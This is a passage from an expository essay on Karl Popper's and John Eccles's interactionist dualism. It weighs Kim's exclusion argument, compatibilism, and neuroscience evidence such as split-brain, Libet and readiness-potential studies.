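4. An event does not have two sufficient causes at once, except in rare cases such as a man whom two marksmen shoot dead at the same instant. Decisions and brain states are not like the two marksmen.
5. So if the brain state was sufficient to move Compton's legs, his decision did not cause them to move.

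The fifth statement contradicts the first, so at least one of the first four must be false. Epiphenomenalists reject the first, while philosophers who identify decisions with brain states reject the third. Popper insisted on the first, accepted the third and seems not to have disputed the fourth, so he had to reject the second.

If the brain works partly by chance, there may be no physical state sufficient for a movement, so the second premise must change slightly to say that the physical facts fix how *probable* each movement is. The argument then works much as before, because the decision contributes nothing further to that probability. Popper therefore could not rest his case on quantum theory and had to let minds alter the probabilities themselves.

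Kim directed his argument mainly at physicalists who do not identify minds with brains. They accept closure, so they cannot reply as Popper does, by rejecting it. In *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005), Kim came to think that we can reduce beliefs and desires to physical states by defining them by what they do. He thought this would not work for the way experiences feel, and was prepared to accept that these feelings have almost no effects.

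Many milder physicalists attack the fourth premise. Stephen Yablo gave the best-known example in 1992. A pigeon that has learned to peck at red things sees a scarlet triangle and pecks at it. The triangle's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, but its being red still seems relevant. The pigeon would have pecked at crimson too, so red better explains what made the difference. Compton's decision may be related to his brain state as red is to scarlet. If a few of his nerve cells had fired slightly later, his brain would have been in a different state, but he would still have made the same decision and boarded the ship.

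Kim's supporters reply that this tells us which description is most informative, not what produced the effect. If causing something just means making a difference to it, Yablo is right and the decision was a cause, but if it means producing the effect by some force or transfer of energy, the brain state alone seems to have been the cause. Philosophers disagree about which of these causation is, and that disagreement is probably the deepest source of the dispute.

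Yablo's pigeon example is less helpful with World 3. Red and scarlet are both properties of the triangle, but the agreement with Yale, like Frisch and Peierls's calculation, was not a state of any person. At most, Compton's *grasp* of the agreement made the difference.

### Determined, and still for a reason

*Compatibilists* hold that people can act freely even if determinism is true. For Hobbes and Hume, an action is free if the agent does it because he wants or chooses to, and not because he is chained or threatened with a gun. Kant called this "a wretched subterfuge", and Popper dismissed it as "largely verbal" and "quite futile".

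Popper dismissed it too quickly, because compatibilists have a good answer to his complaint that determinism would leave reasons with no effect on what people do. Suppose that the state of the world in 1900 fixed every step of Compton's journey. It may still be true that he would have sailed later if Yale had invited him for 12 November, and that he would have stayed in Italy if Yale had cancelled. His movements would then have depended on what he had agreed to do. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), made this kind of responsiveness to reasons the basis of moral responsibility. A man who walks to the ship under hypnosis lacks it, since he would keep walking whatever Yale wrote to him.

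Popper might have replied that the physicist could still predict the whole journey without knowing about the promise. But, as with the deaf physicist, a successful prediction would not show that he had the best explanation.

A more serious objection to compatibilism is that if determinism is true, Compton's journey followed from the laws of nature and the state of the world before he was born. He had no control over either, so it seems he had none over the journey. Peter van Inwagen gave the standard version of this argument in 1983. Compatibilists usually answer that Compton *could* have stayed in Italy in the sense that he would have stayed if he had decided to. Critics find this unsatisfying because determinism implies that, given the past and the laws, he could not have decided to.

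Popper, however, mainly wanted to explain how people can act rationally, not to settle questions of blame or responsibility. In *Conjectures and Refutations* he wrote that he usually avoided talking about free will because he was "not clear enough about what it means". Compatibilism provides most of what his explanation needs. Compton was a reasonable man who kept his word, and it is hard to see how he would have been less reasonable if the probability that he kept it had been 1 instead of 0.99.

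Nicholas Maxwell, a philosopher of science at University College London who had attended Popper's seminars, proposed an alternative along these lines. In *The Human World in the Physical Universe* (2001), he argued that physics is designed to leave out whatever it does not need to predict physical events, including what experiences are like and what actions mean. A physical explanation and a *personalistic* one, based on what someone felt, wanted and believed, can then both be true of the same journey, and neither reduces to the other. On this view, Compton went to Yale because he had promised to, and his doing so broke no law of physics. Maxwell must also explain why the two accounts agree so well, and for this he appeals partly to evolution, which has produced brains whose physical workings make sense as the pursuit of aims.

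### The debate now

Philosophers disagree about which of Kim's premises to reject, and were still arguing about it in 2025 and 2026. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 59 per cent of the philosophers who answered accepted or leaned towards compatibilism. About 19 per cent favoured the view that we have free will and that determinism is false, and 11 per cent thought there was no free will. On the mind, 52 per cent supported physicalism and 32 per cent rejected it. Popper's combination of views is therefore a minority one, though not rare.

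Scientists disagree about it as well. In *Determined* (2023), the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky argued that biology and upbringing leave no room for free will, and that quantum events would at best make our behaviour random. Popper had made the second point himself with his penny. The neurogeneticist Kevin Mitchell replied to views of this kind in *Free Agents*, published the same year. He argues that the physical details do not settle everything an organism will do, and that evolution has produced creatures that use this leeway to act for reasons of their own. This is close to Popper's picture of a loose control that selects among random possibilities, but Mitchell does without a separate mind or a World 3. The problem of the two Comptons therefore arises for him too. He can say that the whole organism settles which of them sails, but he then has to explain what the whole adds to its particles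 and their probabilities, which is the old difficulty about downward causation.

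## The self and its brain

If a mind selects among the brain's possibilities, as Popper thought, it must somehow act on the brain. He worked on this question with John Eccles, an Australian neurophysiologist who had shared the 1963 Nobel Prize for studies of how nerve cells excite and inhibit one another. They had met in New Zealand in the 1940s, when Eccles believed that nerve cells signal to each other by electric currents and his opponents believed they use chemicals. Popper urged him to state his theory precisely enough for an experiment to refute it, and in 1951 an experiment by Eccles and two colleagues did.

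*The Self and its Brain* (1977), by Popper and Eccles, has a part by each man, followed by twelve conversations between them. They admit that they cannot solve the mind-body problem and hope only to shed new light on it. Both were interactionists. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books gave blushing as his favourite example of the mind acting on the body, since embarrassment sends blood into the skin of the face. A physicalist will reply that the embarrassment is itself a state of the nervous system.

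### Learning to be a self

Popper thought that a newborn baby is conscious at a low level but is not yet a self. According to *The Nature of Consciousness*, he held that people construct a self, first by dealing with other people before they can speak, and later with the help of language. He denied that they find out who they are by looking inward.

A child needs theories to become a self. It has to work out that the people around it have feelings and expectations, and that it is a person like them. It has to learn which of the things it sees are parts of its own body, and that this body was still there while it slept. It also needs a theory of time to connect the child who went to bed with the one who woke up. In *Materialism Criticized*, Popper remarks that people who regain consciousness typically ask where they are. He takes this as a sign that conscious people keep a rough map of their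 surroundings, with their own position marked on it. Once people can put such theories into words, the theories belong to World 3, so World 3 helps to form the minds that produce it.

An experiment with chimpanzees supports part of Popper's account of the self. In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup gave young chimpanzees a mirror for ten days, then anaesthetised them and dabbed red dye on their faces. When they woke and saw themselves in the mirror, they touched the marks, but chimpanzees that had grown up alone did not. This difference fits Popper's idea that one becomes a self among others. However, chimpanzees have no human language, so some awareness of oneself seems possible without World 3.

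A human case also suggests that a person can have a self before having much language. In 1970 the authorities in California found a 13-year-old girl, known as Genie, whose father had kept her shut in a room for most of her life. She could hardly speak. After learning some words, she described her father hitting her with a piece of wood, which had happened before she had the words for it. She had apparently remembered it as something that happened to *her*. Popper could answer that she had a simpler kind of self, and that nobody can have a career, a reputation or a promise to keep without language. That seems right, but it is weaker than the claim that language makes people selves.

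There is good evidence that learning a World 3 object changes the brain. In 2010 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults, 10 of whom could not read and 22 of whom had learned to read only in adulthood. The better people could read, the more strongly a patch of the left visual cortex responded to written words. A physicalist can accept this, since teachers and books are physical too.

### Four accounts of a toothache

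Popper distinguished four kinds of materialism, all of which treat the physical world as causally closed. He compared how each would explain a person getting a toothache, telephoning the dentist and going for treatment.

- A *radical materialist* mentions only processes in the tooth, the nerves and the brain, and the sounds that go down the telephone. There is no felt pain.
- A *panpsychist* thinks that all matter has an inner aspect, a little like experience. This applies to the telephone as well as the patient.
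- An *epiphenomenalist* accepts that the pain exists but denies that it has anything to do with the telephone call.
- An *identity theorist* says that the pain *is* a process in the brain, and therefore does lead the patient to call.

Popper considered radical materialism consistent but false. As evidence against it, he cited optical illusions and the work of the Canadian brain surgeon Wilder Penfield, who operated on awake patients and touched the surface of their brains with an electrode. One young South African patient reported laughing with his cousins on a farm, although he knew he was in an operating room in Montreal. Popper thought only a conscious experience could explain such a report, but he accepted that an identity theorist could explain it too.

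Penfield ended up a dualist. He was impressed that he could make a patient's hand move but could never make a patient decide to move it. Later surgeons came closer to producing a decision. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues reported on seven patients whose brains they had stimulated. Stimulating the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, gave some patients a strong wish to move or speak, and a stronger current made them believe they had done so when their muscles had not moved. Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, made the others move without feeling any wish to, and they denied having moved. Penfield's failure to produce a decision was therefore poor evidence that the will lies outside the brain.

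Popper argued against panpsychism by pointing out that a liquid can turn into a solid crystal although the liquid contained no "pre-solidity". Mind could likewise arise from matter that had nothing mental about it. A panpsychist will reply that physicists can explain solidity by the forces between molecules, but nobody has explained experience that way.

Popper also proposed a thought experiment in which a drug wipes out the memory of *q* seconds every *p* seconds, leaving *p* − *q* seconds remembered each time. A person takes perhaps half a second to regain consciousness after a gap. If *p* − *q* is shorter than that, Popper thought, the person will not be conscious at all, rather than having a series of brief experiences and forgetting them. On this view, consciousness needs memory, and atoms have none. Two atoms of the same radioactive isotope are equally likely to decay in the next hour,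 whatever has happened to them before.

Sedatives such as midazolam make this less certain. Patients who have taken one can talk and follow instructions yet remember nothing afterwards, so an experience need not leave a lasting memory. Popper could say that such patients still connect one moment with the next. A panpsychist could then claim that an atom's experience is too simple to need even that connection, and it is hard to see how anyone could test this claim.

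### The polar bear's coat

Thomas Huxley, Darwin's defender, compared consciousness to the whistle of a steam locomotive, which has no influence on the engine. Popper thought that a Darwinian could not consistently believe this. Natural selection is the only known explanation of how anything so complicated and apparently useful evolves. What he said of pain as a warning applies to consciousness in general. Selection could hardly have favoured it if it never affected what animals do.

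Popper called this argument decisive, but it fails if consciousness evolved as a by-product of something useful. The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson gave an example in 1982. Polar bears have thick, heavy coats. The weight is a burden, but natural selection favoured these coats because the warmth helps the bears more than the weight harms them, and a coat that warm could hardly be light. Consciousness might similarly accompany a useful kind of brain without being useful itself. Lindahl (1997), in *Consciousness and biological evolution*, concluded that natural selection does not rule out a mind with no effects, though he still found interactionism more plausible for other reasons. Popper himself had left room for this reply by saying that explanations by natural selection are always partial and incomplete.

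William James gave a better version of the argument in 1890. He noticed that harmful things, such as burns, generally hurt, while useful ones, such as eating when hungry, are generally pleasant. If feelings had no effects, an animal that pulled its paw out of the fire while enjoying the burn would survive just as well as one that suffered. Jackson's bear does not answer this version, because we know why warm coats are heavy but not why a brain process that makes an animal recoil should be unpleasant. The epiphenomenalist can reply that the laws connecting brains with feelings happen to produce this match, but that would be a remarkable coincidence.

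An identity theorist does not need the luck, because on that view the pain is the process that pulls the paw away. Popper saw the attraction of this and called the theory perfectly consistent. He divided World 1 into a purely physical part and World 1m, the brain processes that are also experiences, so that the two can interact by ordinary physical laws. But he argued that the theory fails in the same way as epiphenomenalism. If World 1 is closed, a purely physical account must fully explain the visit to the dentist, so it makes no difference that some of the processes are also pains.

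Popper's summary of the identity theory contains a good answer to the objection that the theory makes pain redundant. The identity theorist U. T. Place had compared a brain process with a cloud, which looks like a white mass from outside and like fog from inside but consists of water drops either way. If fog causes a car accident, a physicist can explain the accident by how the drops absorbed light before it reached the driver. This explanation doesn't make the fog redundant, because the fog was the drops. By the same reasoning, explaining a visit to the dentist in terms of nerve cells would not make the pain redundant if the pain was their activity.

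Identifying pain with brain activity would still not tell us why that activity hurts. This is a serious difficulty for the identity theory, but it is a problem of explanation and has little to do with natural selection. In *Dialogue X*, Popper and Eccles (1977) grant that materialism combined with natural selection cannot be refuted, though they deny that anyone can rationally uphold it.

Popper was more successful against two of the identity theorists' comparisons. They said that science might find that minds are brains, just as it had found that genes are DNA and that lightning is an electric discharge. Popper replied that biologists had always taken genes to be material parts of the cell, and that electric sparks had looked like small flashes of lightning from the start. Neither discovery identified two things that had seemed different in kind. Light would be a better comparison for the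 identity theorists. Few people before the nineteenth century had reason to connect light with electricity and magnetism, yet Maxwell concluded in the 1860s that light is an electromagnetic wave.

### Promissory materialism

Popper used the term *promissory materialism* for the view that materialism is not yet tenable but will be one day. Its supporters expect that as brain research advances, people will talk less about thoughts and feelings and more about nerve cells. They expect the mind-body problem to disappear, just as the problem of how witches deal with the devil disappeared when people stopped believing in witches.

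Popper regarded this as a prophecy without evidence. He said we could just as well abolish elephants by ceasing to talk about them. The comparison is not quite fair. People stopped believing in witches because better theories explained illness and bad harvests, and a materialist may expect better theories to replace talk of beliefs and desires too. In 1981 Paul Churchland argued that our everyday psychology is a theory that has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks and cannot explain sleep, memory or mental illness. Popper had already admitted that scientists might someday reinterpret all reports of experience, but he thought this possibility alone did not answer the evidence that we have experiences now.

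People now often use his phrase more broadly, for any confidence that neuroscience will eventually explain consciousness. Eccles took the same view in a later book. Theosophy Northwest's *John Eccles on Mind and Brain* quotes him as saying that such a belief "must be classed as a superstition".

The promise that science will explain consciousness physically is more credible if scientists have kept similar promises before. In 1900 a chemical explanation of heredity was only a promise, which molecular biologists have largely kept. Researchers have made less progress on consciousness. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years. Koch conceded in June 2023. Even if he had won, an interactionist could have accepted the result, since Popper held that intense brain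 activity is necessary for any mental process.

### A mind that scans the cortex

Eccles had believed in a separate mind since long before 1977, but he had not known what role to give it. In a long reply to the book, the American neuroscientist Roger Sperry (1980) recalls hearing Eccles say at a 1964 conference that neurophysiologists "simply have no use for consciousness" in explaining the nervous system.

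Nerve cells in the cortex form columns, or modules, each about a quarter of a millimetre across and containing several thousand cells. By 1977 Eccles thought that there were perhaps two million modules, and that some were open to what he called the self-conscious mind. As Closer To Truth's *Popper and Eccles interactionist dualism three worlds and the liaison brain* explains, this mind actively scans the modules, selects from what it finds and combines the results into a single experience. It can also slightly change the modules' activity.

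Eccles's main reason was the unity of experience. When you watch a red ball roll past, different groups of cells respond to its colour, shape and motion, and nobody has found a place where all this information comes together. Eccles concluded that the mind brings it together, but this leaves open how the mind does so. If the mind has parts that deal with colour and motion, something must unite them, and if it has no parts, it is hard to understand how it reads two million modules at once.

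### Split brains

Eccles also relied on experiments. In the best known, which began in California in the early 1960s, Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga tested patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million fibres joining the two halves of the brain, to relieve severe epilepsy. A patient looked at a dot in the middle of a screen while a word flashed to the left of it, too briefly for his eyes to move. Information from the left of the dot goes to the right hemisphere, which in most people cannot speak. The patient said he had seen nothing, yet he could reach behind the screen with his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, and pick out the object the word named.

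Eccles inferred that the self-conscious mind deals directly only with the speaking hemisphere, and that the other works like a very clever machine. Sperry, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1981 for this research, thought that both hemispheres were conscious. In 1979 he and two colleagues found that the right hemispheres of two patients could recognise photographs of the patients themselves and of their families, and reacted with suitable emotion. Apart from speech, this seems to be all the evidence of consciousness that Eccles could have asked for.

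Later research has complicated this picture. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two patients who could say, or show with either hand, whether a shape had appeared on either side of the screen, and where. But they could not say whether two shapes on opposite sides were the same. Edward de Haan and colleagues reviewed the field in 2020 and concluded that nobody yet knows whether a split brain contains one conscious mind or two. Some fibres deeper in the brain still join the halves, and one half can pick up cues from what the other makes the body do.

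Neither answer helps Eccles much. If there are two minds, surgery can apparently divide a mind. If there is one mind, and it supplies the unity that the brain lacks, it should be able to compare the two shapes without the missing fibres.

### The timing of a touch

Benjamin Libet, a physiologist in San Francisco, worked with patients who were awake during brain surgery. He found that weak electrical pulses to the part of the cortex that deals with touch produced a feeling only if they continued for about half a second. A single pulse to the skin was enough to produce a feeling, but Libet had evidence that this too required about half a second of brain activity. Stimulating the cortex shortly after a touch could prevent the patient from feeling it.

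He then compared the two. If he began stimulating the cortex and touched the skin 0.2 seconds later, and both feelings took half a second to develop, the patient should have felt the touch second, at about 0.7 seconds. But patients said they felt the touch first. Libet suggested that they referred the feeling back to the time when the first signal from the skin reached the cortex, within a few hundredths of a second of the touch. Eccles did not believe anything in the nervous system could do this, and thought the self-conscious mind had learned to antedate its experiences.

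This conclusion does not follow, because the time at which something happens in the brain need not be the time it represents. A letter that arrives on Friday can describe what happened on Tuesday. Dennett and the psychologist Marcel Kinsbourne made this point in 1992.

Critics have also questioned the half-second delay. In 1981 Patricia Churchland asked people to say "go" as soon as they felt a touch, and they took a little over a third of a second on average. Libet answered that they might have reacted before they were conscious of the touch. Susan Pockett reanalysed his data in 2002 and argued that a touch becomes conscious after about 0.08 seconds, with no referral back in time. Michael Herzog and colleagues, however, argued in a 2020 review that events up to several hundred milliseconds after a stimulus can change how people see it. Researchers still dispute the length of the delay, but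 few of them think a separate mind is needed to explain it.

### The readiness potential

In the 1960s Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke, in Freiburg, asked people to bend a finger whenever they liked while electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's activity. The signal is only a few millionths of a volt and disappears in the noise of a single recording, so the researchers averaged the recordings of many movements, aligned at the moment the muscle became active. A slow change in voltage, the *readiness potential*, began about 0.8 seconds before the movement.

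Eccles took this to be the mind acting on the brain. He thought the mind's influence on any single module must be very weak, so it needed most of a second to shape the activity of many modules until they activated the right cells in the motor cortex.

Libet's later work challenged this reading. In 1983 he and his colleagues had people watch a spot of light going round a clock face and report where it was when they first felt the urge to move. On average they felt the urge about 0.2 seconds before the movement, but the readiness potential had begun about 0.35 seconds before the urge. If the potential shows the mind acting on the brain, the mind began to act before the person was aware of wanting to move.

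Eccles answered in 1985 by suggesting that people tend to act when the activity of the cortex, which rises and falls all the time, happens to be high. If so, averaging backwards from the movements will always show a rise beforehand, even though no decision has yet taken place. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues built a mathematical model on a similar idea, in which random activity drifts up and down and the person moves when it crosses a threshold. The model reproduced the shape of the readiness potential. In 2021 Schurger and three co-authors reviewed the subject and argued that the potential does not show an unconscious decision.

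So the experiment no longer refutes Eccles, but it does not support him either, since the model contains only neural noise and a threshold. The experiment may also have little to do with the decisions that interested Popper. In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues asked people to choose between two charities. The readiness potential was largely absent when the choice determined which charity received a large donation, but it appeared when the choice made no difference to the outcome.

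### Energy and ghosts

The oldest scientific objection to interactionism is that it seems to conflict with the conservation of energy. If a mind changes a particle's path, the particle's energy will usually change, but physicists believe that energy is neither created nor destroyed. Höschl (1994) says in *Knighthood of the Truth* that this was why some nineteenth-century dualists gave up interaction and said that mind and body merely run in parallel.

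Daniel Dennett, who reviewed Popper and Eccles's book in 1979, made the objection in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). He argued that a mind cannot both steer the brain and lie outside physics, because anything that moves a physical thing has effects that physicists can detect. He illustrated the problem with Casper the Friendly Ghost, who glides through walls but can also catch a falling towel.

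The energy objection is weaker than it looks. In mechanics, the energy *E* of a system changes according to

d*E*/d*t* = ∂*H*/∂*t*

where *H* is the formula that gives the energy in terms of the positions and momenta of the particles. The right-hand side is zero if nothing outside the system alters that formula as time passes. Energy is therefore conserved in a system on condition that nothing interferes from outside, and an interactionist says that something does. Anyone who objects that the brain's energy must be constant, apart from what flows in and out physically, has already assumed that the interactionist is wrong.

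But that leaves the interactionist predicting that the energy in a living brain will sometimes fail to balance. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and no measurement is fine enough to exclude a tiny discrepancy in a few cells. But physicists have found no such exception anywhere else. In 1924 Niels Bohr and two colleagues proposed that energy might be conserved only on average in collisions between light and electrons. Within about a year Arthur Compton, the physicist with the appointment at Yale, had helped to show that energy is conserved in each collision.

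Popper had a partial answer to a different complaint, the lack of a mechanism. Descartes's contemporaries could not see how a mind that takes up no space could push a body, because they thought that all causes push. Höschl recounts how Popper traced the decline of this idea from Newton's gravity to modern physics, in which a pair of particles can turn into light, so a cause may be very unlike its effect. However, Eccles could not say how strongly a decision affects a module, whereas Newton could say exactly how strongly the Sun attracts a planet at a given distance. Nor could Eccles explain why a person's decisions affect only that person's own modules.

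Sperry thought that Popper and Eccles had missed a simpler solution. He too believed that conscious experience controls the brain, and rejected the view that it is nothing but the activity of nerve cells. But he compared this control to the way a wheel rolling downhill carries its atoms along, regardless of what each would have done alone. He also compared the mind to a television programme. The programme determines how the electrons in the set move, but someone who understands all the electronics still cannot explain why one character in a play hits another. Sperry insisted that minds in this sense do not disturb the brain's chemistry or break any of its laws. He believed that Popper and Eccles were really relying on the same idea, and that it supported monism.

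Sperry's wheel raises the same difficulty as the ants' jaws. The laws of mechanics, applied to all the atoms and the forces between them, imply that the wheel rolls. So if minds act on brains only in the way the wheel acts on its atoms, the physical world can be closed, but Popper needed it to be open.

### Chance at the synapse

In 1992 Eccles and the German physicist Friedrich Beck proposed a mechanism for how intentions act on the brain. When an impulse reaches the end of a nerve fibre, it may cause a tiny bag of chemicals to empty into the gap before the next cell (*exocytosis*). Often it does not, and Beck and Eccles suggested that the outcome depends on a quantum event, in which a particle may pass through an energy barrier and trigger the release. According to Closer To Truth's *Beck-Eccles's quantum processes in the synapse*, they thought that an intention works by "momentarily increasing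 the probability of exocytosis in selected cortical areas".

This avoids the problem about energy, because the mind makes one of two possible outcomes more likely without pushing anything. Eccles also proposed that each elementary experience, which he called a *psychon*, is paired with one bundle of dendrites, the branches on which nerve cells receive signals. A bundle might have 100,000 synapses, so small changes at many of them could add up.

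But the number of synapses also creates a problem for the proposal. Suppose that impulses reach all 100,000 synapses and that each has a 0.25 probability of releasing its chemicals, independently of the others. About 25,000 will do so, and chance will seldom change the total by more than a few hundred. If an intention raises the probability to 0.3, the total will be about 30,000, which would practically never happen under the original probability. The mind would therefore be overruling quantum theory's probabilities rather than using the freedom the theory allows. Popper had seen in the case of Compton's journey that a free agent would have to do this, so it would not have shocked him, but it means that quantum theory gives the proposal very little support.

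Biologists have also learned much about exocytosis since 1992. Calcium ions enter the nerve ending and bind to a protein, and other proteins then pull the bag and the cell membrane together. Thomas Südhof shared a Nobel Prize in 2013 for working out much of this. The ordinary jostling of molecules at body temperature seems enough to explain why release is so unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness* points out that quantum events certainly occur in the brain, but that whether they matter for mental activity is controversial.

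### Mind as a field of force

Near the end of his life, Popper tried a different approach, comparing minds with physical forces in *A discussion of the mind-brain problem* (Popper, Lindahl and Århem, 1993). Forces depend on bodies, act on them and have a place and a strength, but are not bodies themselves. Libet (1996), in *Conscious Mind as a Field*, quotes Popper's suggestion that the electromagnetic fields produced by nerve cells are the *unconscious* parts of our minds, and that our conscious experiences can interact with them.

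Popper's co-authors developed the idea in *Mind as a force field* (1994). On their interpretation, the conscious mind interacts with random patterns of impulses in the brain through an electromagnetic field. They treated the difference between mind and brain as one between the subjective and the objective, without assuming that the mind is made of something immaterial. Århem (2021) discusses another of Popper's suggestions, that a nerve cell could amplify a very small influence because it fires either completely or not at all.

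*Consciousness and Neural Force Fields* (Lindahl, 2016) compares Popper's hypothesis with the earlier field theory of Wolfgang Köhler, a psychologist who had proposed as early as the 1920s that what we see corresponds to electrical fields in the cortex. Two groups of experiments tested Köhler's theory in the 1950s. Karl Lashley and colleagues laid strips of gold foil on a monkey's visual cortex to short-circuit any such field, and Sperry inserted metal wires and mica plates into the brains of cats. The animals could still recognise shapes about as well as before. More recent experiments on slices of brain tissue show that weak electric fields can change the timing of nerve cell firing, so fields may still play some part in how the brain works.

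Libet had a field theory of his own and proposed a test. A surgeon would cut the nerve connections around a small slab of cortex but keep the slab alive in place. If stimulating the slab still produced an experience the patient could report, something other than nerve fibres must have carried the influence. Nobody has done the experiment.

Popper's version of the idea that the mind is a field faces a dilemma, because he always counted fields of force as part of World 1. If physicists could measure this field, the conscious mind also belongs to World 1, and Popper is an unusual kind of physicalist. If they could not measure it, "field" is only a comparison, and we still don't know how the mind acts on the brain.

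### Body and soul

Popper and Eccles never agreed about where minds come from. Eccles was a Christian who believed that God creates each soul and that it may survive death. One of his reasons was that genes cannot explain why someone is one particular person and not another, since identical twins have the same genes but are two people. But having separate bodies and brains seems to be enough to make the twins two people, just as two coins from the same mint are two coins without any supernatural explanation.

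Popper was an agnostic. He thought that consciousness had evolved because it was useful to animals, and he said in one of the conversations that the idea of living for ever frightened him. He and Eccles also differed over animals. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books was surprised that Eccles doubted whether chimpanzees make tools, whereas Popper saw toolmaking as an advanced form of something that all living things do.

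Sperry worried that readers would take the book as scientific support for an afterlife. He thought the dispute between monists and dualists came down to whether experience can exist apart from a working brain. By that standard Popper hardly counts as a dualist, because he believed that a mind needs a brain. His interactionism implies that the mind can affect the brain, but this doesn't mean the mind can exist without it. If a self needs a brain, a memory and a language, there is little reason to expect it to survive death.

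### What depends on the biology

In Michigan, a year after the book came out, Popper argued for World 3 with almost no reference to physiology. Whether or not Eccles was right about the cortex, unread tables of logarithms contain right and wrong figures, and Frege's axioms were inconsistent before anybody noticed. Even if a physicalist showed that every thought is a brain process, mathematicians would still have to discover the facts about primes.

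Popper's case for World 2, the world of minds, is less secure. He needed something that grasps theories and then moves bodies. Brain processes could do this if they can grasp anything, and the chain from a theory to a harbour would look much the same. But Popper would then have lost the openness of World 1 and his account of freedom, which relies on it. On this point he does depend on biology, because he needs nerve cells to do something that their physics and chemistry would not lead us to expect.

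He also claimed that the main biological function of consciousness is to grasp and criticise World 3 objects. He praised the Australian materialist David Armstrong for treating the mind as if it were an organ, but complained that Armstrong had ignored World 3. If Popper was right, people should find it hard to do much with World 3 objects unconsciously. In 2012 Asael Sklar and colleagues reported that people could solve simple sums they were not aware of seeing, but other researchers who reanalysed the data or tried similar experiments found much weaker effects or none. Those later findings mildly support Popper, though they may fit identity theory just as well.
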